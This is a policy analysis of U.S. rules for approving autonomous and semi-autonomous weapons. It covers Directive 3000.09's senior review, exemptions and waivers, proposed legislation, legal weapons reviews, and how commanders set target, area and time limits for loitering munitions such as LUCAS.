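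Combat in Ukraine has brought wider use of autonomy but few published measurements of it. CSIS describes target recognition and navigation aids as routine there, but judges that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy". By this it means a drone's ability to take a goal, plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and decide how to strike it. CSIS considers Russia's V2U drone the closest. Later in the same analysis, however, it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier judgment. Both statements are analysts' opinions, and neither comes with a count of the V2U's correct and mistaken attacks.

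To test a wolfpack convincingly, testers would hide a few targets among many harmless objects and compare a cooperating group with the same number of aircraft searching separately. They would count missed targets, false alarms and cases in which one aircraft's mistake spread to the others. They would also record which decisions a person made, because an alert operator can improve the results of mediocre software.

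## How a system is reviewed and approved for use

Testers can measure how often a munition attacks the wrong object, but someone must still decide whether that error rate is acceptable in war. In the United States, every new weapon goes through acquisition decisions, safety checks and a legal review. Directive 3000.09 also requires three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, once before development and again before fielding. Most launched effects do not need this senior review, because they carry no warhead or an operator picks the target.

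In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. No new text had become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the only one outsiders can check.

### Two rounds of signatures

The U.S. Department of Defense requires the first approval before formal development begins. Formal development begins at Milestone B in the largest programs, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product, and after the preliminary design review in smaller ones. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. The department requires a second approval before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A working group drawn from these officials' offices, the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's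 testing, legal and AI offices supports them and, on request, advises the services on whether a weapon needs the review.

Before development, the officials review the design and plans to verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, and that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. They also check how the design limits the risk to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they verify that the program has completed a legal review and realistic tests that include enemy interference, and that training has shown operators can use the weapon with appropriate care. The program must also have a way to detect when units start using the weapon in new places or on new data, and proof that programmers can quickly correct unintended behavior.

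The directive defines fielding as operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises and experiments, so the Army did not need fielding approval to fire a Long-Range Precision Munition (LRPM) at Fort Irwin in July. If the munition has a mode in which software picks the target vehicle, the Army will need that approval, or a waiver, before it starts fielding the LRPM in 2027.

An approval covers a particular weapon for a particular use. The program needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Approval to hunt rocket launchers in open desert would probably not cover hunting trucks in towns. But the directive gives no measure of "substantially", so a new review depends on somebody in the program office recognizing that a change is large enough to report.

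### Three drones in the flowchart

A flowchart in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) shows which weapons do not need senior review. A weapon is exempt if it is purely semi-autonomous or similar enough to a weapon that senior officials have already approved. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend occupied bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment rather than people are also exempt.

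A drone might fly ahead of a helicopter and jam any air-defense radar it detects. The directive applies only if the drone counts as a weapon system. In that case it is an autonomous weapon, because software chooses which radar to jam, but it is exempt from senior review because jamming is non-kinetic and the radar is equipment. The exemption makes sense if the jamming affects only the radar, which works again once the drone leaves, but less sense if it also blocks the frequency an ambulance service uses. The flowchart includes no question about such side effects.

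A munition whose operator picks the target is also exempt if it has no mode in which software is meant to pick the target. The directive requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to have programs document this conclusion before development and again before fielding. That record deserves attention because the people who write it may be under pressure to meet a schedule, and a finding of "semi-autonomous" lets them skip two rounds of senior review.

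If the operator gives a munition an area and the category "rocket launcher", and software picks which launcher to attack, no exemption applies and the munition needs both rounds of approval. An abort button does not change this, because the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only defense, and this munition searches for something to attack.

| Drone | Category | Senior review | What would change the answer |
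|---|---|---|---|
| Jams any hostile radar it detects | Outside the directive, or an exempt autonomous weapon | No | Adding a warhead |
| Dives on a vehicle the operator picked | Semi-autonomous weapon | No | Adding a mode in which software picks the vehicle |
| Searches an area for rocket launchers and attacks one | Autonomous weapon | Before development and before fielding | An earlier approval that covers it, or a waiver |

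The Army's interchangeable payloads could let a unit replace the jamming drone's jammer with a warhead, perhaps in an afternoon. If the unit left the target-selection software running, the drone would become a new autonomous weapon that needs review. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for preventing such changes unless they are specifically approved. To do that, commanders have to know which software functions stay active when a payload changes.

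### Testing and waivers

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must pass the tests the directive requires, whichever acquisition route it takes and even if it does not go through senior review. Testers must try the hardware and software in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, attempt cyberattacks, and look for "emergent" behavior, which arises when parts of a system interact in ways the designers did not expect. For systems that use AI, they must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

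The rules require "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated but give no numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum number of trials. Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive also accepts some risk, defining the minimizing of failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never attacked would be safe but useless. But a few officials decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable, and the directive does not require them to publish the figure.

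Testing continues after the main operational trials because the software changes. The directive refers to a weapon's "operating states" and to the state transition matrix, a table of how the weapon can move between them. Suppose a munition has four states: searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking. An update that lets it go straight from tracking to attacking may change only one entry in the table, but it turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Under the directive, such a change "may require" new operational tests of the whole system, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides whether they are needed.

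In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive does not define "urgent" or give the waiver an end date. The testing rules and the services' duty to conduct a legal review still apply, because they appear in other parts of the directive that the waiver clause does not mention. In practice, however, a program with a waiver might proceed with weaker tests, because the officials who would have checked them no longer review it.

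### What officials say about a human in the loop

In June 2026, a defense official gave a reporter a much stricter account of the policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports the official as saying that, according to Directive 3000.09, the military has always kept a human operator in the loop when it uses autonomous systems.

The directive contains no such statement, and it explains how to get approval for weapons that pick their own targets. The official may have meant only that a person launches every weapon and remains responsible for it. By that standard, a soldier who buries a landmine is still in the loop when somebody steps on it a year later. The claim might fairly describe how American forces operate today, but the policy does not require them to operate that way.

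The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It adds that "human judgment over the use of force" does not mean manual control of the weapon, since people can exercise that judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use it. The primer quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander who carefully chose the area, time and type of target could therefore satisfy the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons without seeing the vehicle that the munition hits.

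The primer describes senior review as a requirement for covered "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", but the directive exempts weapons that are only semi-autonomous, which matters for launched effects.

### How many systems have been reviewed

No official count of completed senior reviews is public. The Congressional Research Service gives no number and reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. A law passed for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report to the defense committees, through 2029, on which of these weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The following year's law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of every waiver.

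Even a published count would be hard to interpret on its own. A total of two could mean that the Pentagon has built very few autonomous weapons, that program offices label their weapons semi-autonomous, or that officials rely on waivers. To tell these apart, Congress would need the number of exemptions programs claimed and a sample of their stated reasons.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know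 whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The GAO was checking these principles rather than compliance with Directive 3000.09, ten officials are too few to represent 300 projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying because the directive relies on monitoring to reveal when a weapon has moved beyond the conditions it was tested in. Without it, nobody will know that the weapon needs a new review. The Pentagon's responsible AI division is also short of staff. It received permission to hire 10 people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three of those posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

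### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. Its only paragraph on Directive 3000.09 required the defense secretary to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that.

In late September, the press reported that the revision was still under way. The Pentagon could have issued a new version since then without announcing it publicly, but Congress should know about it, because a fiscal year 2024 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. Until the text is public, claims that the revision has loosened or tightened the rules are guesses.

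In the memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for AI that is reliable, robust and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. Officials could cite the demand for speed to shorten the senior review, or the demand for control to require better abort functions.

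The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, the central phrase of the 2023 directive. It holds commanders accountable, but the obligations listed in that passage concern free speech, surveillance and privacy rather than targeting. The omission proves little, since the memorandum covers far more than weapons, but it is a reason to check whether the new directive keeps the phrase. Dropping the requirement for human judgment while keeping every signature would change more than removing a signature.

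Outside analysts want different changes. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors updating the existing definitions. CSIS wants the revision to count target-selecting software as a weapon system. That would bring some of the unarmed scouts and fire-control networks used with launched effects under the directive's testing rules. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was not very worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

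### The argument over speed

People who want faster approval have a serious argument. An enemy who changes camouflage, decoys or jamming every few weeks can make a munition's software obsolete while it awaits approval. Slow approval can also delay corrected software, leaving a known fault in service. And if automation makes strikes more accurate, as the American government has argued in international talks, delay may lead to the deaths of civilians as well as soldiers. NSPM-11 does not name a weapon that the senior review has held up or give the length of a typical review, though either would strengthen its case.

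A memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows what faster approval could look like. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026 and later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the longer documentation is completed. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon.

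These rules suit weapons that shoot down drones, because each week of delay endangers soldiers under attack, and a mistaken interception usually destroys another aircraft, often an uncrewed one. A munition that searches roads for vehicles poses more danger to bystanders, and its crew can usually wait or use something else. The memorandum does not cover such munitions. If the Pentagon used its methods for them, sharing test results between services would be fairly safe, but interim approval would be much riskier.

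A week after NSPM-11, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth, focusing on the danger to American troops and alliances. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that either might persuade a host country to restrict American bases or close its airspace. An enemy would then have a reason, he argued, to cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. This fits what is known about decoys and spoofing, since an enemy that knows what a munition's software looks for can try to make a friendly vehicle resemble that target.

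Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. Two were whether the Pentagon had studied this threat and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on fielding such weapons, had staff assigned to analyze civilian harm. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following week.

Other senators want to put the rules into law, where a defense secretary could not change them alone. Three days after Trump signed the memorandum, Adam Schiff of California introduced *S. 4697* (Schiff, 2026), a bill on the design and safety of autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the yearly defense bill would require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons and on safety testing. It would also prohibit AI from planning attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but like the directive, it does not define "appropriate".

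### The Coons-Reed bill

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed (2026), is the most detailed proposed replacement. It would copy much of the directive's checklist into law and start the review earlier, before prototyping. Each approval would last three years and also cover substantially similar variants. Weapons that avoided review under the old rules would need one unless the bill exempted them. The Pentagon would report to Congress every year until 2037.

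The bill would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, which the directive does not require. An exception would allow a weapon to operate without continuous monitoring if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, told the congressional defense committees, and met no objection from them within 30 days. For munitions that fly beyond a reliable radio link, the Army would have to support that finding with a direct comparison to supervised munitions, a kind of comparison that armies rarely publish.

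In other respects, the Coons and Reed bill is weaker than the policy it would replace. The directive needs three officials to agree at each stage. The bill would leave both decisions to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology and who would only have to consult the Vice Chairman before fielding. This would remove the reviewers most likely to raise diplomatic or operational doubts.

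The bill's treatment of human judgment is also confusing. It divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels, but defines them by how much danger a malfunction would pose to people and, for weapons, assigns no specific human role to either. A program manager could correctly classify a munition as high-risk and still not know whether a person had to approve its target.

This bill's list of exceptions does not include the directive's exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons. An autonomous jamming drone would therefore need verification under the bill unless it counted as an unarmed platform or as something other than a weapon.

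### The legal review, and what an update does to it

The legal weapons review is older than Directive 3000.09 and separate from it. Lawyers ask whether the weapon is unlawful in itself: whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to carry out these reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own policies also require the reviews. A weapon that passes can still be used unlawfully, so commanders must judge each attack separately.

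Lawyers can complete their review of an ordinary shell by examining its design and tests. A munition that searches for targets is harder to review, because the share of its alerts that are real depends on where people send it. A useful legal review of such a weapon would therefore include conditions, such as use only in open country, and mission planners would have to know about them.

A software update can undermine the basis for a review without visibly changing the aircraft. Suppose an update raises the detection rate in the earlier 1,000-object case from 90% to 95%, but also raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. The software now flags an average of 9.5 targets and about 20 harmless objects, so the share of alerts that are real drops from 48% to 32%. The developer could truthfully announce that the new version finds more targets, even though the evidence a lawyer relied on to approve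 the old version no longer describes the weapon's performance.

The directive requires a legal review when a service intends to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, but its glossary does not define "modification". If every release needed a review, a developer who released software every two weeks would need 26 reviews a year, which would take 260 days even at the counter-drone memorandum's pace of 10 days each. Reviewing only major releases could let many small changes add up unnoticed.

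A sensible compromise is for lawyers and testers to agree in advance which changes need a new review. A new target category, a lower alert threshold, retrained recognition software or a shortcut around the operator's approval should require one, while new maps or a better autopilot might not. The developer would also have to test every release on the same set of recorded images, including many of harmless objects, so that reviewers could spot a rise in false alarms.

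Congress could accidentally weaken this safeguard. Coons and Reed's proposal would require an updated legal review before fielding, but would let the under secretary for research "temporarily waive" it "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The drafters may have meant "no longer than one year". As written, the waiver has no maximum length, and it would be available in wartime, when a munition's software is likely to change most often.

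### The British comparison

The United Kingdom has ratified Additional Protocol I, so for British forces the legal review is a treaty obligation. In its 2022 policy on AI in weapons, the Ministry of Defence rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand.

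British policy, like American policy, therefore does not require a person to approve every target. British ministers have said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. That sounds much stricter than the American directive, which explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved, but the practical difference depends on what counts as "fully" autonomous. A munition that searches a small area for rocket launchers for ten minutes might have enough human involvement under British policy, while under American policy it would be an autonomous weapon that needs two senior reviews. The British test addresses the better question of how much control people have in the actual setting, but the American one is easier to audit because an outsider with access to the files can check whether the officials signed.

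### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would change

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters that would speed up the services' adoption of drones and robots. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes the command's method, "warfighting acquisition", as bringing operators together with entrepreneurs and moving decisions and money closer to frontline units. A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command.

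*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team plans to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operational capability by 1 October. Some of the powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. According to the team's memo, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

Project Agincourt would bring testing closer to the people who want the weapons. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Pentagon's unmanned systems office, which leads the project, will probably handle technology development and developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its specifications. A joint task force would handle training, deployment and operational testing, which checks whether ordinary troops can use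 the system in realistic conditions. A Senate committee has separately proposed a robotics command with its own operational test authority.

Combining these jobs should shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it. It also makes the same organization responsible for deploying a weapon and for reporting when it isn't ready, which is why independent testing matters. Directive 3000.09 gives the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation a role in setting standards and checking results. The revised directive will have to state whether that role covers systems the new command tests.

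MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which Project Agincourt's leaders wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand or cut. Exercises with ordinary soldiers could expose problems that contractors never encounter on a test range. Combat is a poorer test of target recognition, because the unit often cannot inspect what it hit. It may record a hit on a truck as a success without knowing whether the truck carried rockets or food.

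Combat use also counts as fielding under the 2023 directive. Unless the revision changes this, a munition that picks its own targets needs senior approval, or a waiver, before its first combat trial, so its performance in that trial cannot be used as evidence for the approval. The letter also promises each regional commander more freedom to choose a mix of systems. This freedom could lead to more reviews, because an approval for finding ships in the open Pacific might not cover finding trucks on European roads.

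On 1 October 2026, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires, breaching systems and reconnaissance by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review. That fiscal year begins on 1 October 2027, the same day the new command is due to start work. Any of these weapons that select their own targets must go through the senior review by then, under a directive whose next version nobody outside the government has seen.

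## Setting the target, area and time limits before launch

The officials who approve a munition decide what kinds of mission it may fly, but a commander decides whether to launch one at a particular place and time. If the munition finds its own target, the launch order may be the last decision any person makes before the explosion. The commander therefore has to settle in advance what the munition may attack, where, for how long, and when it must abort.

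### What goes into the order

A strike order specifies what a unit is to attack, for what purpose and when. The unit must also follow the rules of engagement, in which a government and its senior commanders set out when and against whom their military may use force. These rules are often stricter than the law. They might forbid an otherwise lawful attack near a hospital, or require a general's approval for every strike inside a city. Lower commanders can usually tighten the rules for their own units, but they need permission from above to loosen them.

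An order to soldiers can leave a lot unsaid. The U.S. Army trains its officers in "mission command". According to an article in Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), this approach relies on the commander's intent and on disciplined initiative, so that junior leaders can act when orders are incomplete or late. A lieutenant who finds rocket launchers parked among refugees will probably realize that the commander didn't want them attacked there, even if the order never mentioned refugees. A munition cannot infer this, so planners have to foresee the refugees' presence and express the restriction as something the munition can measure, such as a boundary on the map.

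The permitted target class can be as narrow as one model of rocket launcher or as wide as "military vehicle". A wide class gives the munition more chances to find a target, but it includes more vehicles that resemble civilian trucks. It also gives the commander less control over which target is struck, since the munition may hit a fuel truck when the commander intended a launcher. A crew could mistakenly leave the previous mission's target list loaded, but can catch this by comparing the loaded list with the written order before takeoff.

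The search area needs an outer boundary and often some excluded patches inside it, such as a village. Planners must specify whether the boundary limits where the munition may fly or where it may strike, because a munition at the edge of its area can detect a vehicle outside it and dive on it. An error in the munition's estimate of its own position also shifts the whole area on the ground.

A time limit set as a duration can shift. If the order allows 40 minutes of searching after arrival and the crew launches an hour late, the munition will search an hour later than the commander intended, perhaps just as a school lets out. Setting a clock time for the search to end prevents this.

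Abort conditions determine when the munition breaks off its attack. They typically include low fuel, too much uncertainty about position, loss of the target during the dive, and an operator's command. Planners must also decide where an aborted munition comes down and whether its warhead stays live, decisions that are easy to neglect. In March 2026 a video circulated of an American one-way attack drone that Iraqi residents had reportedly recovered almost intact, according to TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon's Ever-Growing Dependence*. TWZ does not explain why the drone came down.

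After launch, somebody will often want to change the limits because the target isn't where the planners expected it. It would be sensible to let the operator narrow the limits at any time, by shrinking the area or calling the munition off, but to refer any request to widen them to the commander who approved the strike. Moving a boundary by even a kilometer to include a launcher adds ground that nobody has checked, though it can feel like a technical correction. Investigators could find such changes by comparing the munition's log with the order.

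Handing control to a second crew in flight, as the Army did in its Morocco tests, adds another risk, because that crew has to know exactly what limits the first crew received.

### One attack or many possible ones

How much the commander must judge before launch depends on how the weapon gets its target.

| How the target is fixed | What people must judge before launch | What a person can still judge in flight | What is most likely to be out of date at impact |
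|---|---|---|---|
| Planners set coordinates | The object, the time and the acceptable harm | Nothing, unless the weapon has a link | Whether the target is still there, and who is near it |
| An operator picks it in flight | The area, the permitted class and who may approve a strike | The individual object and its surroundings | Little, if the picture is clear and the link works |
| Software searches for a class | The class, area, period and acceptable harm for any match | Nothing, or only whether to abort | Everything about the individual object |

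A commander who gives the munition coordinates approves one attack, but one who lets it search for a class of target approves every attack it could make within its limits and must be willing to accept the worst of them. If the search area contains a farmhouse, a launcher may park beside it, so the commander must either exclude the ground around the farmhouse or accept a strike there.

TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a class search in Sweden in January 2026 by an ALMA drone from BAE Systems Bofors, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. People drew the map, set the mission parameters and started the system. The drone then found several objects on a snow-covered test range, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone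 but never intervened.

The ranking is a military judgment made in advance. Engineering vehicles matter a great deal on the morning an enemy plans to cross a minefield and much less the next day. If planners reuse a ranking from an earlier mission, the munition could go to the wrong vehicle even if the software labels everything correctly.

### Whether a legal judgment survives the flight

The law of war imposes three main duties on people who plan or decide on attacks: distinction, proportionality and precaution. Additional Protocol I and the Pentagon's law of war manual both contain all three. Because these duties bind people rather than weapons, a commander who delegates a strike has to ask whether a judgment made at launch will still be sound when the weapon arrives.

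Distinction allows forces to attack combatants and military objectives but never civilians or civilian objects. Under the protocol, an object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A rocket launcher is military by its nature and will almost certainly still be military in an hour. A farmhouse used as a command post becomes a civilian object again when the staff move out. A launch decision therefore stays valid longer for equipment with no civilian use than for buildings and trucks that are targets only because of who is using them. Even a launcher can in practice stop being a valid target if friendly troops capture it or its crew surrenders beside it.

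Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Because the rule is based on expectations, a commander who made a reasonable forecast does not break it merely because a bus turns up unexpectedly. But the forecast becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies, because both the likely harm and the military advantage can change. The bus raises the likely harm, and destroying a rocket launcher brings less advantage if it has already fired its last rockets. Software might count the people near a target, but weighing their lives against a military advantage requires knowledge of the wider battle.

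Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. Planners can meet the first two requirements before launch, but the duty to cancel or suspend continues afterward. If nobody can see the target after launch, nobody can learn that the attack should be stopped, so the duty has no practical effect.

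States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances. A commander may therefore have an excuse for lacking video from the weapon if the cause is distance or jamming. A commander who had a working link but left it off to save money would be harder to excuse.

### Six vehicles an hour

An invented case shows how much the area and time limits can do. Civilian vehicles enter a search area at an average of six an hour, and a munition waits there for 40 minutes. On average, four vehicles will enter during the wait. If they arrive independently, at random and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one enters is:

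chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−expected number) = 1 − e^(−4) ≈ 98%

The commander then cuts the area to a quarter and the wait to five minutes. If arrivals are proportional to area, the expected number falls to 6 × 1/4 × 5/60, or 0.125, and the chance of at least one falls to about 12%.

| Search area | Wait | Vehicles expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 minutes | 4 | 98% |
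| Quarter | 40 minutes | 1 | 63% |
| Full | 5 minutes | 0.5 | 39% |
| Quarter | 5 minutes | 0.125 | 12% |

The assumption about area is the weakest one. It might hold for tractors starting up in scattered fields. If vehicles drive in from all directions, the number entering depends on the length of the boundary, and a square with a quarter of the area still has half the boundary. The chance in the last row would then be 22%. If all the traffic uses one road and the smaller area still contains it, the chance stays at 39%. A planner may therefore reduce the chance more by excluding the road than by halving the area.

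Vehicles also travel in groups. If the same six an hour come in convoys of four, the munition will still encounter four vehicles on average in 40 minutes, but the chance that it encounters any drops to 63%. Encounters are less likely, but each one endangers more people.

The calculation includes only new arrivals, so it depends on someone having confirmed that the area was empty at the start. If the area was last observed an hour before the munition arrived, about six more vehicles will have entered by then, and planners won't know whether any have left. They should therefore count time from the last observation rather than from the munition's arrival.

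A vehicle that enters the area isn't necessarily attacked. If the munition's software wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4% in a single 40-minute search and 63% over 25 such missions. The tighter limits reduce the chance over 25 missions to about 3%.

Tight limits also reduce the chance that the munition will encounter a real target. If one rocket launcher an hour enters the full area, under the same assumptions, the chance that one arrives is 49% in the full area over 40 minutes, but only 2% in a quarter of the area over five minutes. Commanders who only tightened the limits in every order would waste most of their munitions. It is better to find the launcher first, perhaps with an unarmed scout, and then send the munition to a small area around it for a few minutes.

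### The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon is already considering systems in which the human decision might come even earlier than a launch order. In April 2026 it approved, but did not announce, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

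In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that "a human initiates actions". It envisions moving to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

In the description of current practice, a person in the loop only has to initiate the action, whereas the term usually means someone who approves each engagement. A soldier who launches a munition to hunt for any rocket launcher in a valley has arguably initiated the action. If AI did so instead, there might be no separate launch order for a particular strike. Commanders would have to set the target class, area and hours in a standing order, perhaps days ahead, and whoever was monitoring would have to notice a bad launch in time to stop it. But the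 published quotations do not define "actions", which could mean anything from turning a camera to firing a weapon.

In the doctrine, the Pentagon also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the document does not provide. It cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. In an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting, it adds that commanders are responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" in their area and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tool they use. A commander who gives a munition 40 minutes to search is therefore responsible for what it does throughout that time.

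In its reply to Bloomberg, the Pentagon insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The reply concerns present systems, so it doesn't contradict the new chapter, which is about future ones. The Pentagon did not say in the reply whether it intends to follow the path the chapter describes. The doctrine does not approve any weapon, because Directive 3000.09 governs approval.

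A Joint Staff spokesperson said that the revision also strengthens guidance on reducing civilian harm. Weeks earlier, the Pentagon had said it was investigating a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The school was next to a naval base. The Bloomberg report does not attribute the strike to AI or to a drone. It mentions targeting experts who hope that more automation could catch mistakes before launch, for example by checking a target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check would be most useful for strikes on preset coordinates, because planners may have no later chance to notice a school.

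### What is known about LUCAS

A LUCAS one-way attack drone's equipment determines whether an operator can change its target in flight or almost every decision must be made in the launch order. Pentagon photographs from November 2025 show two versions. According to TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities*, one appears to be for fixed targets. The other has what looks like a swiveling camera on its nose and a satellite link on its back, which would let operators redirect it after launch and aim it at moving targets. Part of this is inferred from the photographs, but a Central Command spokesman confirmed to TWZ that the drone can operate beyond line of sight.

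Operators may also be able to reach drones that have no satellite terminal. OSMP (2026), an online database of munitions, describes LUCAS drones as able to communicate with one another in flight, so one with a terminal could pass orders to the rest. Operators can therefore set the target before launch and, on at least some versions, change it afterward. No public source establishes that LUCAS searches for a class of targets by itself.

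Cost may affect how often commanders use the link. Reuters reported in May 2026 that SpaceX had raised its monthly fee from $5,000 to $25,000 per terminal after the strikes on Iran began, according to TWZ. The Pentagon's chief spokesman called the story wrong. If the figure is right, connecting a $35,000 drone for its only flight adds about 70% to its price. Commanders would then have a financial reason to fire more drones at fixed coordinates without a link, which TWZ notes LUCAS can do.

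In early March, senators asked Maj. Gen. Steve Marks, director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, how LUCAS uses AI. He said he would have to answer in a classified setting, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper reports that a jammed LUCAS can complete its route and strike without human oversight. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, told the paper that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system", although some of its functions are autonomous.

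Both accounts can be true, because a drone that flies on to coordinates a person chose has not selected a target, even if nobody can stop it. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted a clear answer on AI before the Pentagon scaled up production. Within a week of the newspaper's article, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to scale up. The Pentagon later said that its AI does not select targets, which is the nearest thing to a public answer, but that statement doesn't mention LUCAS.

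Little is known about what the LUCAS drones have hit. They were first used in combat on 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes on Iran. Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran* (2026) lists the targets of the whole operation, including command posts, air defenses, launch sites and airfields, but not which of them LUCAS struck. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, spoke of "countless" one-way drones, and his command declined to give more detail, according to Aerospace America.

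American forces again used one-way attack drones against Iran on 12 July, but Egypt Independent's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026) mentions LUCAS only in a photo caption. Michael Horowitz, who had pushed for LUCAS as a Pentagon official, did not know how forces had used it in Iran when Altman (2026) interviewed him for *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon*.

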